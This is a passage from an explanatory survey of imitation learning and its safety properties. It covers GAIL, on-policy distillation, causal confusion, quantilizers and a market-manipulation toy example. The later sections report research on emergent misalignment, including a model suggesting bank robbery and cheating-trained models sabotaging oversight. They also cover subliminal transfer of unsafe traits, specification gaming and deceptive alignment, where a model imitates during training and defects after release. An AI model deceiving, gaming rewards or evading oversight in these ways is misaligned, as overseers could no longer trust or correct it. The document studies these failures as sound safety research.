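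That result is stated in episodes, but a person who labels data may care more about the number of labels. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyses a version of DAgger called STAGGER, which runs the current policy, requests a label for one randomly chosen state from the run, and updates after each label. After $m$ labels its loss is of order $uH\ln|\Pi|/m$. Cloning gets the same number of labels from $m/H$ episodes, so its bound is $BH\ln|\Pi|/m$, where $B$ is the largest possible total reward. If an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $B/u$. Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps. It matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several of the tasks, though it gained less on the easier ones.

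Interaction may also help when the demonstrator is hard to copy. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong, learn the correction, and match the demonstrator's reward after a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but people do vary their behaviour in ways that don't affect the outcome, and cloning uses data to learn that variation.

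### Inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL

A learner can benefit from interacting with the environment even if the demonstrator answers no questions. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that knowing the transition rule reduces the worst-case loss for a deterministic demonstrator from order $|S|H^2/n$ to at most order $|S|H^{3/2}/n$. Their algorithm copies the demonstrator in the states where it has seen the demonstrator act. In other states, it chooses actions that keep its behaviour over the whole episode close to the demonstrator's. A practical learner usually lacks the transition rule but can run its policy and observe the results.

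Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning then turns that reward into a policy. In the version that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from, the recovered reward solves

$$\min_{R}\Big(\max_{\pi}\big[J(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big]-J(\pi_E,R)\Big).$$

The inner maximum is what the best policy could get under $R$, and the outer minimum selects the $R$ under which the demonstrator does best compared with that policy. The entropy, $\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$, measures how random the policy's actions are. Without the entropy term, a reward of zero everywhere would solve the problem, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

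Ho and Ermon proved that, if $R$ can be any function of state and action, a policy that maximises the recovered reward plus entropy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The proof starts from the problem of finding the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. Each state-action pair contributes one equality constraint, and the recovered reward consists of the Lagrange multipliers for these constraints. A policy that matches the occupancy measure exactly also earns the same expected true reward as the demonstrator, including any hidden penalties.

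With a limited number of recordings, an exact match is a bad goal, because it would forbid every state and action that the recordings happen to lack. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, uses a softer comparison. A classifier, $D(s,a)$, estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator, and the policy learns to fool it:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]$$

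The objective also includes a small entropy bonus. Each training iteration runs the policy, updates the classifier, and takes one reinforcement learning step with $-\ln(1-D)$ as the reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result that the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of distance, between the two occupancy measures. A learner that drifts off the road therefore gets less reward there, even though nobody has labelled those states.

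In the trading example, the best possible classifier gives manipulation a reward of 0.69 if the assistant manipulates on 0.1% of mornings, as the traders do. The reward is 0.10 if it manipulates on 1% of mornings and 2.4 if it does so on 0.01%. This pushes the assistant towards the traders' rate whether it manipulates too often or too rarely, so GAIL copies their misconduct as faithfully as the rest of their behaviour. When the assistant matches the traders perfectly, every plan gets a reward of 0.69, so the reward no longer favours any of them.

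### How the proxy problem comes back

Even when the aim is to copy behaviour, recovering a reward can be useful because the reward can in principle be reused. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a reward as more portable to new situations than a policy, which is all GAIL aims to produce. An agent that maximises a recovered reward might also do better than the demonstrator, but it would then be maximising a proxy.

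Suppose a trader works in a market where manipulation is impossible and takes the aggressive plan every morning. The reward "more profit is better" explains this behaviour perfectly. An assistant that maximises that reward in a market where manipulation is possible will manipulate every day. The demonstrations contain no evidence about whether the trader would have refused to manipulate.

A reward can also be wrong because its assumed form is too simple. Ho and Ermon point out that if no reward in the allowed class explains the demonstrator well, the learner may do well on every reward in the class without behaving like the demonstrator. If we assume that the original traders' reward is proportional to profit, the fitted reward is about −0.4 per unit of profit, because they mostly choose the cautious plan. With the entropy term, the resulting policy matches the traders' average profit of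 1.906, but it manipulates on 1.3% of mornings, 13 times as often as they do. Its average true value is 0.56, compared with 1.81 for the traders.

The flaw may show up only when someone reuses the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied rewards learned from preferences between pairs of behaviours. Researchers usually judge such a reward by the policy trained alongside it, but some of these rewards failed to train a new policy from scratch, probably because a new policy passes through states the old one had stopped visiting, where nothing had corrected the reward. Reward models for language models can also pick up people's biases, such as the preference for longer answers described in the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

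### On-policy distillation

For language models, a second model can play the part of DAgger's demonstrator. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model computes how probable each of the student's tokens was, given the text before it. The penalty for token $x_t$ is

$$\ln\pi_{\text{student}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is $\ln 50\approx3.9$ nats. The expected sum of these penalties over text the student writes is the KL divergence from student to teacher. The update makes heavily penalised tokens less likely, and the cycle repeats.

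This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning on a maths problem typically gives one number for the whole answer. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning receive heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer receives almost none because it follows predictably from the text before it. The teacher's probabilities measure what the teacher would write next, not whether the answer is correct.

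The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares this method with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on a teacher's outputs. AIME'24 is a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
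| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines added a comparison with further supervised fine-tuning. Its student scored 60% on AIME'24 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts and 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation. The lower figure assumes that the teacher's answers already exist. Nobody ran the longer fine-tuning, so the ratio depends on the earlier trend continuing.

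A later and more thorough test is much less favourable to distillation. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. It measures compute in arithmetic operations, including the teacher's. With a separately trained teacher, distillation generally did worse. On a coding benchmark, GRPO reached 46.4% with $0.6\times10^{18}$ operations, while distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% with $45.7\times10^{18}$. Distillation did better on maths when the student wrote only one answer per prompt, but not on code.

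It isn't clear why the results differ so much. GPU hours and arithmetic operations are different measures, and the students had different starting points. However, Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuned students, and GRPO still did better. The match between teacher and student seems to matter. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the two need compatible patterns of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training.

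A teacher matches the student most closely when it is made by applying reinforcement learning to that same student. Liu and colleagues found that distillation from such a teacher recovered its maths score with a fiftieth of the operations that GRPO had used to reach it. This is in line with an earlier estimate by Thinking Machines of a 50- to 100-fold reduction. Distillation saves no operations on a single task, because the teacher is already the desired model. It helps when developers train separate specialists and merge them. For maths and code, training two specialists and distilling both into one student took 42% fewer operations in total than GRPO needed to reach the same score on both subjects together. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 also merge specialists by distillation.

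Thinking Machines calls the distillation score "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns a high probability. But this shows only that the student resembles the teacher, so a specialist teacher that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning can pass the habit on. The resemblance can also break down in unfamiliar text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, students of separately trained teachers wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit, and some repeated themselves endlessly. This may be because repetitive text is easy to predict, so once a student starts repeating itself, the teacher also assigns a high probability to more repetition and the penalty nearly vanishes.

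### The unfinished learner has to act

Interactive training works by letting a policy make mistakes, and those mistakes can do harm. In Super Tux Kart, the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but a real car can't be reset this way. Letting the demonstrator share control reduces the danger, and in Super Mario Bros. it didn't worsen performance. Mario travelled slightly further on average when the planner acting as demonstrator started with 100% of the control and its share halved each round (3,030 units, against 2,980 when the learner took full control after the first round). But DAgger's guarantee requires the demonstrator's average share to shrink towards zero, so the learner must eventually act alone.

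Using fewer labels can make the exposure worse. With episodes of 1,000 steps, ten demonstrations provide 10,000 labelled states. STAGGER needs 10,000 runs of an unfinished policy to get as many, because it labels only one state per run. GAIL needs no new labels, but its policy learns by trial and error, and the classifier penalises an action only after the policy has taken it. The policy can make these mistakes safely in a simulator if the simulator is accurate about the states that matter. If a language model only writes text, its mistakes are harmless as long as nobody acts on them. An agent with access to tools has to run its commands to find out what happens next, so its developers need an isolated environment for training.

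Zhang and colleagues use noisy demonstrations, which avoid handing control to the learner. However, these demonstrations show recovery only from disturbances the noise produces, and the learner may make different mistakes.

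## What imitation copies, and how far it can go

If imitation works, the copy should be about as safe and capable as its demonstrator. However, a learner can match its training data closely and still have learned the wrong thing, or more than its developers intended.

### The safety case

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human. Such behaviour becomes less likely as an imitator improves, whereas a reward maximiser that improves also gets better at exploiting whatever its reward omits.

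Imitation doesn't require anyone to write a complete reward. The trading firm doesn't have to explain what is wrong with manipulation, because a perfect copy manipulates no more often than the traders do, even if nobody knows about the hidden cost. If hidden costs and benefits can take any form, exact copying is the only strategy with a guarantee.

Real copies are inexact, which matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the copy's probability of causing any event is within one percentage point of the demonstrator's. A disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a million episodes could then happen in 1% of the copy's episodes.

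Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, get a tighter bound from an imitator that asks for help. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability, $\theta$, to hand the decision to the demonstrator. As long as the estimates really are too low, an action that the demonstrator takes with probability $p$ has a total probability of at most

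$$p+\theta p=(1+\theta)\,p.$$

If the imitator queries the demonstrator with probability 10% at each of 20 decisions and never again, a one-in-a-million disaster has a probability of at most $1.1^{20}\approx6.7$ in a million. The queries quickly become rarer as the imitator learns.

This safety case covers only pure imitators. The leading language models are reinforcement learning agents penalised for diverging from a purely predictive model, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

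### Copying the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake because the light is on. Despite having more information, it then drives worse than a policy that sees only the road and learns to brake for pedestrians.

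Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps in every 400. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver only at the first step of braking and the first step afterwards, an error rate of 0.5%. On its own it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking. Held-out recordings don't reveal the problem, since the light and the braking go together there too. This failure is consistent with the theory of cloning, since the quadratic bound allows a loss of 800 here and, under the log-loss analysis, every episode is bad. The correct rule would fit better with enough data, but a learner may need a lot of data to select it.

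De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a number on the screen. Policies given this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better but scored lower when they played. An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which the paper reprints, shows the same pattern. A policy given the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

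The 2019 paper's remedy is to train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then test which inputs it should use. The test can involve asking the demonstrator or measuring total reward over trial episodes. With trial episodes, the method found the right inputs for MountainCar and Hopper, two standard control tasks, after tens of episodes. But it needs inputs that separate the relevant factors from the irrelevant ones, and asking the demonstrator didn't work on the Atari games. Using total reward also means the method again depends on the reward being right.

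Most later remedies rely on some knowledge of what is likely to mislead the learner. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets policies that repeat their previous action, and needs only recorded demonstrations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to identify misleading inputs, then hides them from the learner, but its method was tested only on two simple simulated tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during the demonstrations.

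Researchers also disagree about why imitation fails. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes classic failures to the policy's own actions changing the states it encounters. That fits the brake light example, since the light misleads the car only once the clone controls the brake. But the explanation doesn't fit an example in *CIVIL* (2025), where a robot learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it in training. The robot fails when someone moves the bowl, whatever the robot has done.

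In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this family of problems a "standing hazard", because no fix for one case has been shown to transfer to another. They found a new case in robots that learn from corrections. A large base model proposes an action $a_b$, an operator overrides it with $a_h$, and a small network learns the difference, $\Delta=a_h-a_b$. If the network also receives $a_b$ as an input, it can produce the $-a_b$ term by copying that input with the sign flipped. It then has to learn the operator's entire action from scratch, which wastes the base model's skill.

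The correction's error, $\Delta-(a_h-a_b)$, equals $(a_b+\Delta)-a_h$, which is the error of a policy that clones the operator directly. So if the network can represent any function, the two problems have the same solutions, however much data there is. Guo and colleagues therefore hide $a_b$ from the network. With two hours of human data, their system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%, although this gain reflects the whole system, not only the hiding of $a_b$.

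### Emergent misalignment

A set of demonstrations covers only some situations, and the guarantees for cloning apply only to those. Two policies can fit the data equally well and behave very differently elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

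Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 other prompts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. When they mixed correct and wrong answers, the effect appeared at 25% wrong answers for health and 75% for code.

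Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A malicious character is likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the new examples but also brings out the character's other habits. To test this, they broke GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

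It is less clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so size can't be the only factor. In the 2026 paper, stopping training early usually avoided the effect and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

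The evidence that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse has also weakened. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% in 35 training steps, each using four examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

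### Subliminal learning

Training examples can pass on a trait even when they look harmless, unlike the visibly bad examples in emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

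Part of the explanation is that the teacher and student began with the same weights. Suppose a small change $\Delta$ to those weights gave the teacher its trait. On the training inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

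$$\Delta\cdot J^\top J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's on that step, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats.

Two later studies differ on how fragile the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights whose size depends on a number called the rank. Learning from a teacher that preferred wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but the effect was smaller at higher and lower ranks. Changing the system prompt between training and testing mostly removed the effect, as did training all the weights. However, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, found the effect at every rank after adjusting the learning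 rate and adding data. It also found the effect when training all the weights, with up to a million examples.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share initial weights, although the effect is much weaker when they don't. They compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference.

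| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The frequency of each number carries part of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another.

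A person shares no weights with a language model, so these results matter mainly for models that learn from other models. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation can also pass on preferences, even though the student wrote all the training text and none of it mentioned the animal. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student agent inherited its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records that contained only safe behaviour. So a developer can't make a teacher safe to copy just by deleting its bad actions from the data.

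### The performance ceiling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) concludes that imitation is unlikely to compete with other training methods in the long run, because even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source. The imitator can still outperform its source in some ways, such as by acting faster or more consistently.

Consistency can matter a lot. Suppose a person makes each of ten decisions correctly with probability 0.9, and all ten must be right. The person succeeds 35% of the time, and so does an exact copy. A copy that always takes the person's most common action succeeds every time, provided that action is always the right one. In the trading example, the traders' most common plan is not the right one. It is the cautious plan, so a copy that always follows it never manipulates, but earns 1 per morning instead of 1.81.

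A copy can also combine different people's strengths. If one doctor is right about 90% of heart cases and 60% of skin cases, and another has the reverse accuracy, each is right 75% of the time on an equal mix. A copy trained on each doctor's work in their own speciality can reach 90%. It can work around the clock, and developers can run thousands of copies. These advantages don't let it make decisions that none of the demonstrators could have made.

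*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes an agent that pursues reward but assumes the worst about what it doesn't know, and asks a mentor for help when its prospects look poor. The paper proves that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor. It gives only informal arguments and a toy example for the claim that the agent would often do much better.

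### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it can reinforce successful actions that no demonstrator would have taken. In the Qwen3 comparison, it raised a model's maths score well above what fine-tuning on a teacher's answers had achieved. That score measures skill on the kind of task the model trained for, not how each method changes behaviour elsewhere.

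Training a model to behave badly on some tasks can make it behave badly on others, whether the training uses imitation or reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in four domains, and it often became broadly misaligned. They interpret this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify", since a grader's single score contains far less information than thousands of written answers. When they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it showed no misalignment on their main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems increased specification gaming outside coding.

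The starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, an o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard version, whereas safety training made little difference when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning reinforces what the model already does. If a model gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing none to reinforce. Fine-tuning can supply that answer directly. But the two experiments used different models, so the training method may not explain the difference.

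### Stronger systems from imitated reasoning

One way past the ceiling is to have many imitators work together. In factored cognition, a copy of a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes them to other copies, and combines their answers. If each copy passes on five questions and the tree has four levels, 156 copies contribute to one answer. Each does only what a person could do in a short time, but the group can do work that would take one person weeks. But if every copy must be right and each is right 99% of the time, the tree succeeds only 21% of the time, so the copies would have to check one another's work.

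*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes asking a model to predict what people would do in circumstances that have not occurred. For example, developers could ask for a paper that a talented research group might write after ten more years of work. The model could produce ideas that nobody in the training data had, but nothing beyond what some conceivable human could do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* makes the more modest suggestion of using imitators as research assistants on other approaches to alignment.

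### Whether an accurate predictor has to plan

Predicting people well may require planning, because people plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that an imitator that can simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan, and some critics fear that this ability could start to serve goals other than imitation. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal and a set of possible actions, and that it only outputs a plan. To imitate a person, the system has to work out what the person would do, but it doesn't have to carry out some better plan for taking over the world.

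David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised a different worry: "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first rule instead. Cohen and Hutter answer that people's actions are easy to distinguish from optimal ones, since nobody in the data takes over the world to make sure a task gets finished. This answer is convincing for a broad dataset but less so for a narrow one, such as the records of a trader who always takes the most profitable plan because manipulation happens to be impossible.

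They also consider a story by the writer Gwern Branwen in which a language model comes to believe that it is continuing a tale about a superintelligent AI, and acts the part. Emergent misalignment makes it more plausible than it once seemed that a model could come to believe this, because fine-tuning can evidently push a model towards a villainous character. Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that, even if the model acts the part, an accurate imitation of a human author wouldn't contain a working plan, because the author doesn't know how to take over the real world.

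Cohen and Hutter spend longest on the argument about deceptive alignment, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network might develop an internal agent with its own goal. The agent would imitate people during training so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would come to believe in a future beyond the current calculation, because that belief wouldn't improve its predictions. However, text about computers and AI training is common in the data, and some current models behave differently when a prompt identifies a task as a test. Those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their behaviour isn't clear evidence of what imitation alone produces.

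Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that the internal agent would be redundant during training. Another part of the network must already compute what a person would do, and the agent would only ever approve the result. Training should gradually replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They admit this isn't conclusive, since the imitating part and the agent might share the same parameters. Even then, they expect training to gradually remove the agent, but they are less confident in arguments that depend on a network's architecture, because nobody knows what future architectures will look like.

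## Quantilizers and their guarantee

A perfect copy of the traders is as safe as they are, but it chooses the cautious plan half the time because they do. A quantilizer also draws its plans from the traders' distribution, but favours those with higher proxy reward. A short proof gives an upper limit on the hidden harm this selection can add.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It also presents quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough.

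Satisficing alone isn't reliably safer than maximising. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement. A trading assistant that accepts any profit of 4 or more might settle on manipulation. A satisficer needs a way to reach ordinary plans first, and a quantilizer's base distribution provides one.

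### Definition

A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by proxy reward. To approximate a 0.1-quantilizer, an engineer can draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, rank them, and choose one of the top 100 at random.

For the exact definition, let $\pi_0(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and let $F(a)$ be the total base probability of all the actions ranked above it. (Any fixed order will do for ties.) The quantilizer chooses $a$ with probability

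$$Q_q(a)=\frac{\min\{\pi_0(a),\ \max(0,\;q-F(a))\}}{q}.$$

An action entirely inside the top fraction has its base probability divided by $q$. The action on the boundary gets the remaining probability, and actions below it get none. With $q=0.3$, for example, the trading assistant chooses manipulation with probability $0.001/0.3\approx0.003$, the aggressive plan with probability $0.199/0.3\approx0.663$, and the ordinary plan with the remaining probability of about $0.333$.

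At $q=1$ the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser, but only among actions the base distribution can produce. If a fifth plan would earn a profit of 50 but no trader would choose it, the quantilizer won't choose it at any $q$.

The fraction $q$ is a share of base probability, not of the number of plans. Manipulation makes up only 0.4% of the top quarter of the trading table by base probability, though it would fill the whole top quarter if plans were counted equally. Listing 1,000 slight variations of a dangerous plan therefore doesn't push other plans out of the top fraction, because the variations divide the plan's small base probability among them.

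### The cost bound

Let $c(a)\ge0$ be the hidden cost of each action. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_q(a)&\le\tfrac1q\,\pi_0(a) &&\text{for every action, by definition}\\
Q_q(a)\,c(a)&\le\tfrac1q\,\pi_0(a)\,c(a) &&\text{because } c(a)\ge0\\
\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]&\le\tfrac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c] &&\text{after summing over actions}
\end{aligned}$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the proxy reward, so the bound holds however badly the designers wrote that reward. They don't need to know the hidden cost either. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else, the bound limits the probability of the disaster.

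MIRI gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that plan, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most one in 10 million, even if the plan scores highest. The same limit applies to handing the task over to a maximiser, which would be an effective way to satisfice, but a person would be unlikely to do it.

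The bound also holds exactly for the practical version with a finite number of draws. Suppose the engineer draws $N$ plans and picks one of the top $m$ at random. The expected cost of the pick is the total cost of those $m$ plans divided by $m$. That total can't exceed the total cost of all $N$ plans, which is expected to be $N$ times the base average. The pick's expected cost is therefore at most $N/m$ times the base average. With 1,000 draws and 100 finalists, the factor is 10, as before.

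Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has checked any particular apple. If there are 1,000 apples and someone picks at random from the reddest 200, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1 in 200.

The guarantee limits how much harm a quantilizer does on average, to at most a fixed factor times the base distribution's average, so a single random choice can still be harmful. The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time, and over many decisions the factors can multiply.

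### The trading assistant as a quantilizer

The table gives the results for the four trading plans at different values of $q$.

| $q$ | Chance of manipulation | Average profit | Expected hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 0.1% | 1.906 | 0.1 | 1.806 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.812 | 0.2 | 2.612 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 4.03 | 0.5 | 3.53 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.06 | 1 | 3.06 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 4.6 | 10 | −5.4 |
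| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | 100 | −90 |

The best value of $q$ is 0.2, which gives nearly twice the true value of copying. The assistant has then dropped the cautious and ordinary plans completely, so a smaller $q$ can only replace aggressive mornings with manipulation. Below about 0.043, the assistant does worse than the traders it draws on.

In every row, the expected hidden cost is exactly $0.1/q$, the most the bound allows, because manipulation is the most profitable plan and the only one with a hidden cost. If the same average cost came from the cautious plan instead, at 0.2 per cautious morning, the 0.5-quantilizer would incur no hidden cost.

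The firm can't calculate the last two columns, because it doesn't know the hidden cost. But if it is willing to assume that the traders' average hidden cost is at most some number $k$, it can calculate a guaranteed true value for each $q$:

$$g(q)=\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\tilde R]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

The firm can find the best $q$ by starting with a tiny fraction and widening it one plan at a time. Widening raises $g$ as long as the next plan's profit is higher than $g$, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average if it is above the average so far. With $k=0.1$, the guarantee is 3.53 once the aggressive plan is included. The ordinary plan earns 2, so adding it would lower the guarantee, and the firm should stop at the aggressive plan.

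| Assumed limit on the traders' average hidden cost | Best $q$ | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | −90 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.81 |

If the assumed cost is ten times too high, the assistant copies the traders and loses about half of the achievable value, but if it is twenty times too low, the assistant manipulates the market every morning. The best $q$ jumps from 0.2 to 0.001 as soon as the assumed cost falls below 0.006.

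Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the base distribution's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. They warn that designers can keep adjusting a parameter that seems to improve performance until the system fails, and that the failure may be sudden. The table of results shows this apparent improvement, with profit rising from each row to the next.

Records of past behaviour help to bound the average cost but are not enough on their own. If the firm has 1,000 recorded mornings without any manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At a cost of 100 each time, that is an average of 0.3 per morning. A bound also requires knowing how costly an unseen action would be, which the records don't show.

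A suitable base distribution can also be hard to find because a random action from it has to be safe, while a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem with quantilizers. Trading meets both conditions, because the traders already choose the best acceptable plan on one morning in five. But if the task is to cure a disease, and only one plan in a million from the base distribution would work, then $q$ has to be about one in a million, and the bound allows any harm to become a million times as likely. Quantilization is therefore best suited to tasks that people can already do and that only need to be done somewhat better.

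### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better trade-off between proxy reward and worst-case cost when all we know about the cost is that it is never negative and averages at most $k$ under the base distribution.

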